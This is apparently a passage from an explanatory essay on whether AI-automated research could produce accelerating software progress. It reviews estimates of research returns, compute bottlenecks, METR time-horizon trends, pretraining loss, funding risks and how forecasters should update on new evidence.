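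Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but when r is 1.5, research capacity grows fast enough to make up for it. So evidence that AI research has diminishing returns doesn't show that progress will slow once AI does the research. The acceleration can't go on forever, though, because the doubling times would add up to less than four years, after which efficiency would be infinite. Physical limits must lower r before then.

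The value of r determines whether doublings get faster or slower, but the size of the change also depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. With no duplication (λ = 1), an r of 1.5 would make each doubling take 21% less time than the last, instead of 13%.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers look for a period when efficiency grew at a steady rate. Steady growth requires R^λ to grow as fast as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. This means r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

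Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) brings together estimates for several kinds of software:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 |
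| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Epoch AI made all but the last of these estimates. For image recognition, it compared the fall in the computing needed to train a system to a fixed standard with the growth in the number of researchers in the field, and got a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher, because Forethought simply divided the median algorithm's improvement, 28% a year, by the roughly 7% yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees.

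Forethought then adjusted the estimates to include more than better training methods. Other gains, such as better prompting and running models faster, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities that efficiency figures miss might raise it by another factor of two. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software. But the historical gains came while computing power was growing, so Forethought lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and each is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

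More recent estimates haven't settled the matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r at about 1, because efficiency and research input had both been roughly tripling every year. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for all software improvements combined. If research input triples each year, those two figures imply r values of 0.4 and 2.1.

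Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that a single measure of research input treats quantity as a substitute for quality. The standard model implies that a company could replace its best researcher with enough first-year computer science students. Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, research gets stuck on the tasks that still need people, while improving only capability spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

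Growth keeps accelerating only if the returns on both efficiency and capability exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates them at 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22). Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

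### The limit set by experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI greatly increased the supply of research labour while the number of chips stayed fixed, the wait for experiments could hold up progress.

How serious this is depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra labour can make up for missing computing. The next table shows what happens to total research effort when labour grows and computing doesn't, if both start out equally important:

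| Increase in research labour | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

When σ is above 1, growth can accelerate if r is above 1. When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly records for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing the companies used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which means labour could replace computing fairly easily.

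They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its newest models. Each of these experiments needed more computing power as the models grew. With this measure, σ was about zero, which would make extra labour useless without more large experiments.

The choice between these results depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. But as Whitfill and Wu note, better algorithms also make the newest models effectively larger by the same factor, so a company can't run more experiments at that size than before.

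Whitfill and Wu can't settle this with their data. They had no separate record of research computing over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

### The case for a slowdown

AI doesn't yet do all of AI research, so research input rises more slowly than the growth model assumes. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. If r is about 1, each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

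Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude the feedback was not yet strong enough.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

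Some improvements to AI software can happen only once, such as Tadepalli's example of removing duplicated text from training data. Others can yield only limited gains. If a calculation already runs at half its maximum speed, researchers can at most double its speed. AI may therefore cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", which ends when other parts of the system start to hold back progress. The apple-picking model describes a similar pattern.

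Better software may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others that found new methods improved large models much more than small ones. If that is generally true of AI research, better methods would bring smaller gains once training runs stopped growing. But researchers may have focused on methods for large models because they expected to have more computing power, and they might find different methods if computing power stopped growing.

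### The case against a slowdown

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the strongest recent evidence against an early slowdown. It found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that this rules out the strictest version of the computing limit, in which extra research labour is useless without extra computing. Growth in research labour had sped up, but growth in computing hadn't, so under that version progress should hardly have accelerated.

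Davidson still thinks that computing power could become a limit later, and that the feedback "could go either way" once AI does all the research. This matches the table above, where extra labour can nearly double research effort before reaching the ceiling, even at σ = 0.5. A single doubling in speed therefore can't rule out a ceiling just above it. METR also said that the evidence behind its finding had several plausible interpretations.

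Cunningham and colleagues report two signs that AI's contribution is growing. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's figure measures use rather than results, but a company probably wouldn't divert that much computing from other research unless it expected a benefit.

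Forecasters have disagreed about how much AI progress will accelerate. In an August 2025 METR study, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which counts both hardware and software gains, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system could exist without making progress accelerate indefinitely, so these forecasts are about different events.

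Even if progress slows after full automation, it could be very fast at first. Forethought considers a case in which r is only 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in one month. Each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in under a year.

### What the measurements show

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of progress in AI agents. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then tests how often a model succeeds at it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person ten hours, however long the model itself needs.

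From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled every 196 days, and every 131 days from 2023. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 110 days, a pace at which it grows tenfold in a year. In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour on the older tasks. By the time of the report, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

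A doubling of the time horizon isn't a doubling of A, so this trend gives no direct estimate of r. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could distort the historical trend, but it can't easily explain the latest progress, because the best models' time horizons are now far beyond 30 minutes.

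The human times are a greater concern for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such trends with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Real work is messier than a test, which alone could explain the gap in length. The slower growth is better evidence against the trend, though the data cover only four months at one company.

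The benchmark results may therefore exaggerate how fast AI is improving at research as a whole. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks with easily checked answers. Newsroom America reports that in METR's latest tests, models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

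Pretraining loss also points to an acceleration. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and OpenAI published it for 13 models, using text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. These figures don't depend on estimates of how long tasks take humans. But they don't separate better methods from larger training runs, so they can't show whether research productivity rose.

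### If spending stalled

All these trends depend on rapidly growing effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the staff of leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. So, as with chips, steady or even accelerating progress doesn't show that improvements have stayed easy to find.

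Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounted for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power accounted for the rest. If that split still holds and computing power stopped growing tomorrow, the time horizon would at first double about every 8 months instead of every 3.6.

Software progress would then slow too if research input stopped growing. In the growth model, an initial efficiency growth rate of g would fall to g/(1 + βgt) after t years of constant research input. If efficiency has been tripling each year and β is 0.4, its growth rate would halve in about 2.3 years, and the time horizon would by then double only about every 16 months. If AI took over more of the research, it could raise research input without extra spending and offset some of the slowdown. The slowdown would be worse if software progress depended on larger training runs.

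A spending stall would therefore look much like a shortage of ideas, even if r hadn't changed.

There is little sign so far that a lack of customers will stop AI companies from spending. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in the first part of 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, pay for most of these companies' spending. If investors lost confidence, AI progress could slow while the models were still improving. Local opposition could also slow progress. Opponents got at least 20 US data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

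### How to update a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research is slowing, then learns that a model's success rate on a fixed list of problems has fallen. The selection effect makes such a fall very likely either way, perhaps 95% likely if research is slowing and 90% if it isn't. The forecaster should therefore raise the estimate only to about 51%.

It would be stronger evidence of a research slowdown if successive models, given the same budget, made smaller and smaller gains on the same sound problems while research spending kept rising. If, for illustration, that pattern were 60% likely when research is slowing and 20% likely when it isn't, a forecaster who saw it should raise the chance of a slowdown from 50% to 75%. The increase would be smaller if the pattern were also likely without a slowdown, so the forecaster needs to estimate that probability too.

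When a new model jumps ahead of the trend, a forecaster has to decide whether progress has moved ahead once or will stay faster. A one-time jump worth four months of progress brings every later milestone forward by about four months, but if progress becomes 1.63 times as fast, each later year brings an extra seven and a half months of progress at the old pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an informal reanalysis of METR's chart for Anthropic, found a speedup of that size after allowing for a jump with the Mythos models. The fit was good, but it was one of several ways to draw lines through a few points. Later models will show more clearly whether the faster pace lasts.

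The absence of a jump needs the same caution. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that models hadn't reached the eight-hour time horizon that very fast progress might have produced. Greenblatt concluded that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. That was a reasonable reading of the data, but the acceleration METR later found at Anthropic began about two months afterwards.

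If a benchmark stalls and an audit finds its tasks sound, the next step is to check whether other tests have stalled too. A slowdown across many tests is much stronger evidence, but its interpretation still depends on research input. A slowdown while research input kept growing suggests that r has fallen, but if input stopped growing, the growth model predicts a slowdown even with the same r.

Forecasters most need to know how quickly software efficiency is growing if they are to judge whether progress could sustain its own acceleration. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate removed 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Acceleration became self-sustaining in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.
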